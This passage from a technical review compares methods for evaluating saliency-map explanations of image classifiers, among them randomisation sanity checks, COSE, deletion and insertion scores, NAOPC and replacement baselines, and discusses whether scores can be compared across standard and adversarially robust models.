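No model was consistently more explainable than the others across six explanation methods and four data sets. Robust models did better with some methods and worse with others. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, consistently beat random noise. With the plain gradient, the Bayesian network had the best scores.

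On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad ranked first and the plain gradient second for the standard model, and the order was reversed for the other two models. Grad-CAM ranked last for all three, although it had ranked first for all of them on insertion. Nielsen and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the first convolutional layer instead of a late one, so its poor result is weak evidence about Grad-CAM as people normally use it.

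The study is weaker evidence against the robustness hypothesis than it may seem, because none of its models was trained adversarially. Resisting random noise is much less demanding than resisting a worst-case alteration.

The score itself would also be a poor way to test adversarially trained models. By definition, the gradient is the direction in which a small change affects the output most. A score that rewards heatmaps for changing the output when added to the image will naturally favour the plain gradient. If the gradient points towards higher loss, adding it is essentially an adversarial attack, which an adversarially trained model has learned to resist. Its accuracy would fall slowly, and the score would call its heatmap unfaithful because the model is robust. (If the heatmap is instead the gradient of the class score, as the paper describes it, adding a little of it should make the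 model more confident in that class, and it is not clear why accuracy should fall at all.)

### How strong the adversary should be

Training against a stronger adversary does not always improve explanations. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on 2,400 photographs of skin lesions from three diagnostic classes, with various limits on the Euclidean size of the adversary's changes to an image. At limits of 4 and 7, the gradient heatmaps were sharper than the standard model's and lay mostly on the lesion. At a limit of 9, noise began to return, although the heatmaps still followed the lesion.

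They judged the heatmaps by eye because they considered the available quantitative scores unsuitable for adversarially trained models. The exact point at which noise returns therefore means little, and they suspect the best strength may even differ between images. Some heatmaps from robust models also marked hairs or dark regions of the photograph. A doctor would find such a heatmap less plausible, but it is the more useful explanation if the network really used the hairs.

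Margeloiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the later layers of a robust network with ordinary training, which made its heatmaps less noisy than before. They suggest that robust early layers, which extract simple features such as edges and colours, may be enough for a coherent heatmap. If so, a network could lose some of its robustness and still produce coherent heatmaps.

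## The view that the explanation method matters more than the model

In the comparisons of standard and robust models, the choice of explanation method often affected the score more than the choice of model did. If this is typical, anyone who wants reliable heatmaps should focus on the method before the classifier.

This view has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, some methods are unreliable on any model, so researchers can rule them out permanently. In the weak form, reliability depends on the combination of method and model, so a method may work well on one kind of network and badly on another. The weak form is in some tension with the claim that the method matters more than the model, since a method that outperforms others on one model may not do so on the next.

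### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The best-known evidence for the strong form comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a classifier. Some methods' heatmaps looked very similar to these outlines. A convincing heatmap is therefore no evidence that the method depends on the model, and they designed two randomisation tests to check whether it does.

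The first test scrambles the model's weights:

1. Compute a trained network's heatmap for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one closest to the output, with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. After every step, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

In a variant, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the others intact. They measured similarity by SSIM, by the rank correlation of the pixel importances (with and without their signs), and by a correlation of the edge directions in the two heatmaps. The networks were an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and several small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

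In the second test, the experimenters shuffled the training labels so that they had nothing to do with the pictures, and trained the same architecture until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can only do this by memorising, and this one's accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. The experimenters then compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network on the same test images.

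The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their heatmaps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from the result. Randomizing the weights did not change either method's heatmaps on any architecture or data set. Shuffling the labels visibly changed guided backpropagation's heatmaps, but they still gave positive importance to most of the digit.

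In maps from Integrated Gradients and the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the image, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The maps' rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when signs were included.

Multiplication by the image explains most of this. For example, part of a digit might have pixel values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the zeros are background. If the trained network's gradient is (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.2), the product is (0, 0, 0.5, −0.2). A scrambled network with gradient (−0.6, 0.4, −0.3, 0.7) gives (0, 0, −0.3, 0.7). A display that ignores signs would mark only the digit in both cases, even though each pixel's effect has the opposite sign in the two networks.

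Grad-CAM passed, but the result is not clear-cut. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were at the top of the range, close to those of the two methods that failed, so someone who had used only SSIM might have rejected it too. Grad-CAM heatmaps are smooth blobs, and SSIM may rate two such blobs as similar even when they rank the pixels differently.

These results also raise a doubt about some of the evidence for the accuracy hypothesis. Guided Grad-CAM was one of the two methods in the crowdworker experiment with VGG-16 and AlexNet. If its heatmaps depend mostly on the architecture and the image, the workers may have been responding to the difference between the two architectures rather than to what the networks had learned. However, Guided Grad-CAM's heatmaps tended to align better with the object as the bird and Kahikatea networks became more accurate during training, so the heatmaps must depend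 at least partly on the weights.

### Whether the result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the failure of guided backpropagation may be due more to MNIST and ImageNet than to the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a network with random weights may respond to the digit, and a heatmap for the trained network should mark it too. The two heatmaps would then be similar even if the method were perfectly faithful to both networks. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, could have the same problem to a lesser degree.

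They express this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter uses, so a test on one task cannot isolate the effect of the model on the heatmap. Their corrected measure averages over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x),$$

where $S(x;M)$ is the heatmap of model $M$ for image $x$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained network. The original test is the special case with only ordinary tasks in the sum.

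They then invented tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere different from an untrained one:

- In the first, they deleted the bottom half of every second MNIST digit on average, and the network had to decide whether an image was complete.
- In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% test accuracy.
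- In the third, each image combined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two determined the label, and a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

Guided backpropagation passed this time. Its heatmaps for the trained networks differed visibly from those for untrained ones, and on the combined images they marked the espresso but not the baboon. The plain gradient did equally well. The second task is particularly good evidence because it compares two trained networks on the same kind of image, and the heatmap marked whichever object was relevant to the network's task.

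This refutes the strong form for guided backpropagation, since the method clearly depends on the model in some cases. However, the evidence is example heatmaps rather than similarity scores over a whole test set. The averaged measure is also flawed, because one large difference on an invented task makes $\Lambda$ nonzero even if the difference is zero on every task that anyone cares about. Someone looking at an ordinary photograph of a bird still cannot use guided backpropagation to tell a trained Inception v3 from a scrambled one. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) draws a narrower conclusion, which seems right here, that a failed test shows that an untrained architecture can produce convincing heatmaps for particular combinations of method and task, not that the method ignores the weights in general.

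### Repairing the test

The choice of similarity measure and random noise in the heatmaps are separate weaknesses. Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed a change for each. Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test) reduces the influence of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT scrambles all the weights and checks whether the heatmap becomes more complex, instead of comparing heatmaps for similarity. They report that both versions make the test more reliable. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes the same two modifications.

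Efficient MPRT tests whether a heatmap becomes more complex when the network is scrambled. We can measure complexity by the heatmap's entropy. The car heatmap with importances 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 has an entropy of 1.14. If scrambling the network made the four pixels equally important, the entropy would rise to 1.39, the maximum. A method that returned fresh random noise would pass the original test but fail this one, because the complexity of its heatmaps would not rise on average. This is an improvement, but the test assumes that explanations of trained networks are simple, which may be wrong for a classifier that uses the whole picture.

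No version of the test can establish that a method is faithful. Suppose a method computes the plain gradient and then flips the heatmap from left to right. Flipping both the original and the scrambled heatmap changes neither their rank correlation nor their entropies, so the flipped method passes whenever the plain gradient does. But it marks the left side of the picture when the network used the right. Dependence on the weights is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation of what the model learned.

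A high score is also not always better than a moderate one. In the top-down test, the lower layers keep their learned weights until late and continue to respond to the same parts of the image, so a faithful heatmap may keep some of its structure. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) finds that randomisation tests rank methods differently than measures of faithfulness to the model's output do, and warns against using the tests as the main criterion for choosing or discarding a method. The tests work better for ruling out methods whose heatmaps barely change when the model changes.

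### Seven methods on four architectures

A method should react when the model's behaviour changes and stay the same when it does not. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, combined these two requirements in one score. Consistency is the average SSIM between the heatmaps for an image before and after a change that leaves the predicted label the same, such as a flip, a small rotation or a change of contrast. (For flips and rotations, they first turn the second heatmap back.) Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM over cases in which the predicted label does change, either because the image changed or because an earlier checkpoint replaced the final model. The score is the harmonic mean,

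$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2\cdot\text{consistency}\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}\times 100\%.$$

A method that returned the same heatmap for every image would have no sensitivity and so would score zero. Using checkpoints also avoids random weights, which nobody would encounter in practice.

The experiment covered seven methods, five data sets and eight models. The models used four architectures, each with either supervised or self-supervised pretraining. Two were convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and two were transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16. Three of the methods are new to this report. Grad-CAM++ weights the feature maps with second-order gradients, BlurIG integrates gradients along a path of increasingly blurred images, and Guided IG follows a path determined by the size of the gradients.

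The table averages the published scores for each architecture over the five data sets. The last column gives the paper's own overall averages, which differ slightly from the averages of the rows.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 64.7 |
| BlurIG | 60.7 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 63.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 | 61.3 |
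| LIME | 58.0 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 53.7 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Guided IG | 50.6 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 | 54.6 |

Grad-CAM came first in 65% of the experimental settings and BlurIG in 22.5%, but Grad-CAM's overall lead is only about 1.4 points, and on ResNet-50 it scores below BlurIG. The main reason is the bird data set, where Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 scored 44.0, compared with about 62 on each of the other four data sets. Telling similar species apart depends on small details, and the broad regions Grad-CAM highlights hardly move when the prediction changes from one species to another.

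The method matters only somewhat more than the model in these results. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, differences between methods account for about 43% of the variance among the 28 scores for individual architectures, differences between architectures for 35%, and particular combinations of the two for 22%. As an example of the effect of combinations, Grad-CAM++ ranks second of seven methods on ConvNeXt but last on ResNet-50.

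Daroya and colleagues conclude that most methods explain transformers better than convolutional networks, and they found the transformers' heatmaps more coherent. They suggest that attention helps because it gives the network a view of the whole image. Averaged over all seven methods, ViT-B/16 scored 62.8, Swin-T 60.6, ConvNeXt 60.0 and ResNet-50 54.1. Much of the gap between the two families comes from ResNet-50's low scores, since ConvNeXt nearly matches Swin-T. With Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt beats both transformers on all five data sets. The claim about transformers may be true of ViT-B/16, but two networks per family are too few to support it in general.

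COSE also does not measure whether a heatmap marks the evidence the classifier used. A method could draw a ring around the centre of every picture, with a different radius for each predicted label. The ring would stay the same under flips, rotations and changes of contrast, and it would change whenever the label did, so the method would score very well while revealing nothing except the label. Grad-CAM's first place shows that its heatmaps change with the prediction and are otherwise fairly stable, which is useful but weaker than faithfulness.

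A ranking can also depend on which methods and scores an experimenter includes. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, criticise earlier comparisons for testing only a handful of methods, relying on one or a few metrics and ignoring the model's architecture. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods, and they released all 326,000 heatmaps and 378,000 metric scores. Other researchers can use these to check whether a method keeps its lead when the score or the network changes, without regenerating the heatmaps.

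### Eight networks under noise

The ranking of two methods can reverse from one network to the next even when the score stays the same. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues studied how far noise changes the heatmaps for medical images. They used four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and ConvNeXt) and four transformers (ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT), all with accuracies between 91% and 95% on skin lesion images, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They applied eight explanation methods to the convolutional networks and two others to the transformers, so the results do not show which type of network has more stable heatmaps.

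For natural noise, they lowered the contrast, compressed the images as JPEG files or added speckle. The table gives the SSIM between the heatmaps before and after these changes, for two methods on the skin lesion images.

| Noise | Method | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | Grad-CAM++ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Lower contrast | SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
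| JPEG | Grad-CAM++ | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| JPEG | SmoothGrad | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Speckle | Grad-CAM++ | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Speckle | SmoothGrad | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Grad-CAM++ is more stable on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 under all three kinds of noise, but SmoothGrad is more stable on ConvNeXt. The weak form predicts such a reversal. However, Repetto and colleagues introduced a score that first averages each heatmap over small neighbourhoods, so that slight shifts have little effect. By that score, Grad-CAM++ is more stable on all four networks, including ConvNeXt.

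The results for lower contrast are the easiest to interpret, because accuracy hardly changed. JPEG compression reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 91% to 77%, so changed predictions may have caused some of the changes in the heatmaps.

They also used an adversary that tries to alter the heatmap while leaving the label alone. If $P$ is the set of most important pixels in the original heatmap $I(x)$, the adversary looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

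$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} I(x')_i + \lambda\, L\big(x', f(x)\big),$$

where $L$ is a loss that rises if the network abandons its original label $f(x)$. No pixel may change by more than 2/255 of its range. On the skin lesions, this reduced SSIM to between 0.27 and 0.33 for the plain gradient, but only to between 0.62 and 0.84 for SmoothGrad.

SmoothGrad was the most stable method overall for convolutional networks, which is unsurprising because it is designed to average out noise. This stability is not evidence that SmoothGrad is more faithful, because averaging could also remove real differences in how the network treats two images.

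### Matching the method to the network

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, propose a rule for predicting which pairings of explanation method and model are reliable. Under this rule, which they call the native-readout hypothesis, an explanation is less faithful the greater the structural distance between the method and the mechanism the model uses to reach its decision. The distance is small when the method reads quantities that the network uses to pass information forward, and larger when it reconstructs importance from gradients or can only assign importance to large regions.

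Their example of a close method is Attention Rollout for vision transformers. In every layer of a transformer, an attention matrix determines how much information each image patch passes to the others and to a summary token, from which the classifier takes its decision. Rollout averages the matrices of layer $\ell$ into $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, adds the identity matrix $I$ because part of the signal skips the attention step, and multiplies through the layers:

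$$R^{(\ell)} = \big(0.5\,\bar A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I\big)\,R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I.$$

The row of the final matrix that belongs to the summary token is the heatmap.

They trained four networks on wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon disc failed inspection. The data set has about 173,000 labelled maps in nine classes. They used Attention Rollout to explain ViT-Tiny, and Grad-CAM to explain DenseNet-121, a ResNet-18 with added attention modules, and Swin-Tiny. Swin-Tiny is a transformer, but like a convolutional network it keeps a grid of features that shrinks from stage to stage, so testing it can show whether Grad-CAM needs convolutions or only such a grid. As a control, they also applied one method, RISE, to all four networks.

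They then repeated the experiment on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of industrial products with and without defects, using networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the deletion scores for one training run per network; lower is better. "Own method" means Rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the others. Macro-F1 measures classification quality, giving every class equal weight.

| Network | Macro-F1, wafers | Own method, wafers | Random pixel order, wafers | RISE, wafers | Own method, MVTec | RISE, MVTec |
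|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.853 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| ResNet-18 with attention | 0.849 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.792 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.747 | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

The wafer results match the hypothesis. Rollout, the method used for ViT-Tiny, had by far the best score of the networks' own methods and led in all three training runs and in eight of the nine classes. Grad-CAM did about as well as deleting pixels in random order. ViT-Tiny was also the worst classifier, so a simpler decision rule might have made it easier to explain, but it kept its lead on the 140 images that all four networks classified correctly. With RISE, the networks' scores were almost the same, which suggests that the earlier differences came from the methods and not from what the networks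 had learned.

The low resolution of Grad-CAM probably accounts for much of its failure. For these 64-by-64 images, the last feature map of Swin-Tiny is only 2 by 2, whereas Rollout had a 16-by-16 grid. In their standard form, the two convolutional networks shrink an image by the same factor as Swin-Tiny. A 2-by-2 heatmap can mark little more than a quadrant of the wafer, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps of both convolutional networks tended to mark the same quadrant whatever the defect.

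To separate resolution from directness, Jia, Zhao and Li applied Grad-CAM to the last layer of ViT-Tiny, where the grid is as fine as Rollout's. The deletion score was 0.492, again close to random order, and they concluded that directness itself matters. But Grad-CAM may have been misapplied. If the classifier reads only the summary token, the patch outputs of the last layer cannot affect the class score, so their gradient is zero and the heatmap is blank. One of the paper's illustrations shows such a blank Grad-CAM heatmap for ViT-Tiny. If the method was misapplied, the paper's estimate that directness explains 42% of Rollout's advantage means little. A better comparison used the attention of the last layer alone, which scored 0.367 on average, against 0.211 for full Rollout. Following attention through all the layers therefore seems to help.

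On MVTec the order of the networks' own methods changed, and Rollout went from best to worst. Jia, Zhao and Li suggest that the attention of a pretrained network may be poorly matched to the new task. This is possible, but they offer the explanation after the fact. Their hypothesis as first stated does not predict the change, because Rollout uses the attention matrices just as directly in a pretrained network. Rollout's heatmaps overlapped best with the marked defects, at 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM, so on these photographs the most plausible heatmaps were the least faithful by the deletion score. The order on the wafers also changes if the deletion test blurs pixels instead of setting them to zero.

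The results for RISE show most clearly that no ranking of methods holds everywhere. RISE tied with Grad-CAM for first place in the comparison over ten ImageNet networks, and it beat every other method by a wide margin on the wafers. On MVTec, it did worse than Grad-CAM on three of the four networks, and finer masks did not fix this. Jia, Zhao and Li therefore do not claim a general ranking, and they treat faithfulness as a property of the combination of model, method and way of removing pixels.

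The strong form of this view holds only for methods that hardly react to the model at all, and even guided backpropagation is not a clear case. For other methods, a good result on one network is a reason to try the method on another, but it still needs to be tested there. Comparison with random pixel order is an easy first test, and on the wafers it showed that some smooth, plausible heatmaps had almost no value. Jia, Zhao and Li did not report this comparison for MVTec, so it is unclear whether Rollout's 0.770 or RISE's 0.938 on those photographs is any better than chance.

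## Whether scores can be compared between different models

Two explanation methods tested on the same network are scored under the same conditions. Testing the accuracy and robustness hypotheses requires comparing different networks, so the conditions differ. If a robust ResNet-50 scores better than a standard one, its heatmaps may be better explanations, or adversarial training may have changed something else that affects the score.

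### Confidence

Adversarial training makes networks much less confident. Nourelahi and colleagues measured mean confidence on photographs that both the standard and robust versions of a network labelled correctly. It was 0.89 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the robust one, and 0.87 and 0.41 for the two versions of MobileNet. A deletion curve starts at the network's confidence in the intact image, and an insertion curve ends there. A less confident network therefore tends to have a smaller area under both curves, which improves its deletion score but worsens its insertion score.

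Suppose a standard and a robust network have equally good heatmaps, in the sense that their curves are identical once we divide them by the initial confidence $c$. If the relative areas are 0.3 for deletion and 0.7 for insertion, the scores are $0.3c$ and $0.7c$:

| Network | Confidence | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Robust | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

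The robust network scores much better on deletion and much worse on insertion than the standard network, even though the comparison is set up so that neither has better heatmaps.

Nourelahi and colleagues found that a network's mean deletion score tends to rise with its mean confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.88. For individual images, pooled over ten networks and nine explanation methods, the correlation was 0.78. Insertion and deletion scores also had a correlation of 0.86, so a heatmap that does well on one usually does badly on the other. For a photograph of a pay phone, for example, the CAM heatmaps of the standard and the robust GoogLeNet look much alike, yet the robust network has the better deletion score and the standard network has the better insertion score.

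The paper advises against using either score to compare models whose confidence differs. This advice seems right, and it also applies to the paper's own comparison of standard and robust models.

### Dividing by the initial confidence

The obvious correction is to divide each score by the network's confidence in the intact image. In the invented example, this returns both networks' scores to 0.3 and 0.7. Nourelahi and colleagues did not try this, but the table approximates it from their published averages by dividing each network's mean score by its mean confidence.

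| Architecture | Insertion ÷ confidence, standard | Insertion ÷ confidence, robust | Deletion ÷ confidence, standard | Deletion ÷ confidence, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.094 | 0.073 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.094 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.121 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| MobileNet | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.099 | 0.083 |

The insertion result reverses. Before the division, the standard network won in all five architectures, and afterwards the robust network does. On deletion the robust networks keep their lead in four of the five. So the two scores now mostly agree, and they agree in favour of the robustness hypothesis. (A ratio of two averages is not the average of the ratios for single images, so the small differences, such as the one for DenseNet-161 on insertion, may not survive a proper calculation.)

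This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because the division does not remove all of the effect of confidence. Across the ten networks in the table, the rank correlation between confidence and deletion is 0.98 before the division and still 0.65 after it. For insertion, the correlation falls from 0.96 to −0.29.

We expect some of the bias to remain after the deletion score is divided by the confidence, because probability is not proportional to evidence. Dividing all of a network's logits by the same constant greater than 1 makes it less confident without changing its predicted labels. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, and the logit for "car" exceeds all the others by 9. Four pixels each contribute a quarter of this lead. The confidence is then 0.89, and the deletion score is 0.25, or 0.28 when corrected. Dividing every logit by 1.26 lowers the confidence to 0.56 and the deletion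 score to 0.12, or 0.22 when corrected. The corrected score is better, even though the network's relative reliance on each pixel hasn't changed.

On a blank canvas, the insertion curve in this example is the deletion curve reversed, so the corrected insertion scores are also 0.28 and 0.22, but the less confident network now does worse. The remaining bias therefore favours robust networks on deletion but not on insertion. It could explain their lead on deletion in the table but cannot explain their lead on insertion, which makes the insertion result more interesting.

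Confidence also cannot explain every disagreement between the deletion and insertion scores. When Nielsen and colleagues calculated both from accuracy instead of probability, the two scores still ranked the explanation methods very differently on the same network, so a difference between networks cannot be the cause. For the standard ResNet-18, Integrated Gradients came first of six methods on deletion and last on insertion. Grad-CAM was the only method that beat the random heatmap on insertion and the only one that did worse on deletion.

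### Models with different limits

Two models can have different scores even if they have the same output and perfectly faithful explanations. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this for the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in output as features are removed. It uses four toy models, each with four features and an output of 1.0 when all the features are present. The table gives each model's lowest and highest AOPC across all orderings of the features.

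| Model | How it computes its output | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for features 1 to 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Adds 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for features 1 to 4 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Adds 0.7 if feature 1 *or* 2 is present, and 0.3 if 3 *or* 4 is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Adds 0.7 if features 1 *and* 2 are present, and 0.3 if 3 *and* 4 are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

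In the first two models, the correct importance of each feature is the amount it adds to the output. Removing model 1's features from most to least important produces cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For model 2, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Model 2 scores higher only because its output depends mostly on one feature. Dividing by the initial output doesn't change either score, because both models start at 1.0.

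The problem is worse for the other two models, 3 and 4. Model 3 keeps its output until both features of a pair are removed, whereas model 4 loses its output as soon as one is removed, so the worst possible explanation of model 4 has a higher AOPC than the best possible explanation of model 3. Comparing their scores would show how the two models combine features but nothing about the explanations.

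*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* found small improvements in AOPC, of 0.03 to 0.07, for robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Adversarial training also made the heatmaps sparser, so perhaps the robust models relied on fewer pixels. That alone could raise AOPC by this much.

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale the score by the limits for each model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}.$$

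After rescaling, a perfectly faithful explanation of either additive model scores 1. In tests on twelve language models, the highest achievable AOPC on the same data set averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, and rescaling could substantially change which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. For one model and a single input, rescaling cannot change the order of the explanation methods, because it applies the same formula to every method's score. The problem therefore affects comparisons between methods much less than comparisons between models.

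Nobody can find the limits for a photograph exactly, because its features can be ordered in too many ways. Even twelve features have 479 million possible orderings. Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a beam search, which builds an ordering one feature at a time and keeps only the best few candidates at each step. For an image cut into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, keeping five candidates would require about 190,000 passes through the network, compared with 8,000 for a typical RISE heatmap. That is a lot of computation, but it is possible for a few hundred images.

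Images may pose a more basic difficulty. The search looks for the ordering that makes the output drop fastest. For a standard network, this could be an ordering that produces strange, misleading images instead of one that removes the evidence first. A robust network might be less affected by such images, and its limits would then differ from the standard network's for reasons unrelated to the evidence either network uses.

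### What replaces the removed pixels

The same difficulty affects ordinary deletion and insertion scores. If replacing pixels affects one network less than another, its curve will stay higher whatever the heatmap marks. The replacement value can also have its own meaning. Nourelahi and colleagues give the example of a matchstick photograph, in which zero-valued pixels represent darkness.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. They computed the scores for more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated this with different replacements. Some added noise, some used a single value such as zero or the mean, some shuffled or averaged pixels locally, and some preserved part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods changed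 considerably from one replacement to another, and the same happened with a vision transformer.

The instability also occurs in linear models. For example, a linear score might give pixel 1 a weight of 2 and pixel 2 a weight of 1, in an image where their brightnesses are 0.2 and 0.9. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by its weight times its brightness, which is 0.4 for pixel 1 and 0.9 for pixel 2, so a heatmap that ranks pixel 2 first gets the best deletion score. If removing a pixel instead means dimming it by 0.1, the score drops by 0.2 for pixel 1 and 0.1 for pixel 2, and the best heatmap ranks pixel 1 first. Picard and colleagues state a general version of this for linear models. With zero as the replacement, the optimal methods include Integrated Gradients, RISE and the product of gradient and image, while with uniform noise they are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Both groups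 are correct, but the first measures the effect of turning a pixel black and the second measures the effect of changing it slightly.

Rankings by insertion hardly depended on the replacement, but this stability is not evidence that insertion measures faithfulness better. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the area under the insertion curve comes from images whose internal features in the network are far from those of the nearest ordinary image. The curve starts from an entirely artificial picture, so the methods that score well are those that make it resemble an ordinary image in the fewest steps. For deletion, 80% of the area comes from images that are still fairly normal, and there the choice of replacement matters.

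It also suggests that the robust networks may lead on insertion after we divide by confidence because they recover sooner from a nearly blank picture, rather than because their heatmaps rank the pixels better. Dividing by the curve for a random heatmap, as Nielsen and colleagues did, should help to separate these explanations, because random removal replaces just as many pixels. The correction is imperfect because random removal leaves holes scattered over the whole picture, while removal by a smooth heatmap cuts out one large region, and a network unfamiliar with both may still react to them differently.

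A good replacement should remove the evidence without producing an unfamiliar image, and none of the existing ones that Picard and colleagues tested did both. The replacements that removed evidence most effectively also made the image least like an ordinary photograph. Filling the removed region with a generative model did not solve the problem either. With most replacements, the network confidently predicted some class even when the replacement filled the whole image. If that class is the one under study, the deletion curve never comes near zero, and dividing by the initial confidence will not correct this.

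Picard and colleagues generate a separate replacement image for each network, designed to make all the features in its second-to-last layer zero, which leaves the network almost nothing to base a prediction on. They report a better compromise between the two aims than with existing replacements. The replacement would be about equally uninformative for a standard and a robust network, but the two would no longer be tested on the same altered pictures. Being equally uninformative seems more important here, since identical grey holes are not really the same test if they act as evidence for one network and not the other. However, Picard and colleagues ranked methods rather than networks, so their results don't show whether the new replacement would change a comparison between standard and robust models.

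*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) introduces the in-domain single-deletion score, which is meant to avoid unfamiliar images and allow comparisons between models. When 23 explanation methods were ranked by this score, Integrated Gradients could surpass activation-map and perturbation-based methods, contrary to Nourelahi and colleagues' ranking. Among ImageNet models, there was a trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality. If the score works as intended, this trade-off is fairly direct evidence against the accuracy hypothesis, and better evidence than a comparison of raw deletion scores would be.

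### Agreement with human masks

Localisation scores avoid the problems of confidence and replacement because the network sees only the intact photograph. But they have another problem when the networks differ. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* that agreement with human masks mainly evaluates the model, not the explanation method.

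To support this, they tried to change the heatmaps of a network while keeping its predictions equally good. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect lung conditions in chest X-rays and then fine-tuned it on 668 X-rays with masks drawn by radiologists. The loss had an extra term for the difference between the heatmap $g(f,x)$ and the mask $M(x)$:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{x}\|g(f,x)-M(x)\|^2, \qquad \alpha = 1.$$

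Fine-tuning a second version of the network with the inverted mask pushed its heatmap away from the condition. All heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for classification and the hit rate, a pointing-game score, both measured on separate X-rays.

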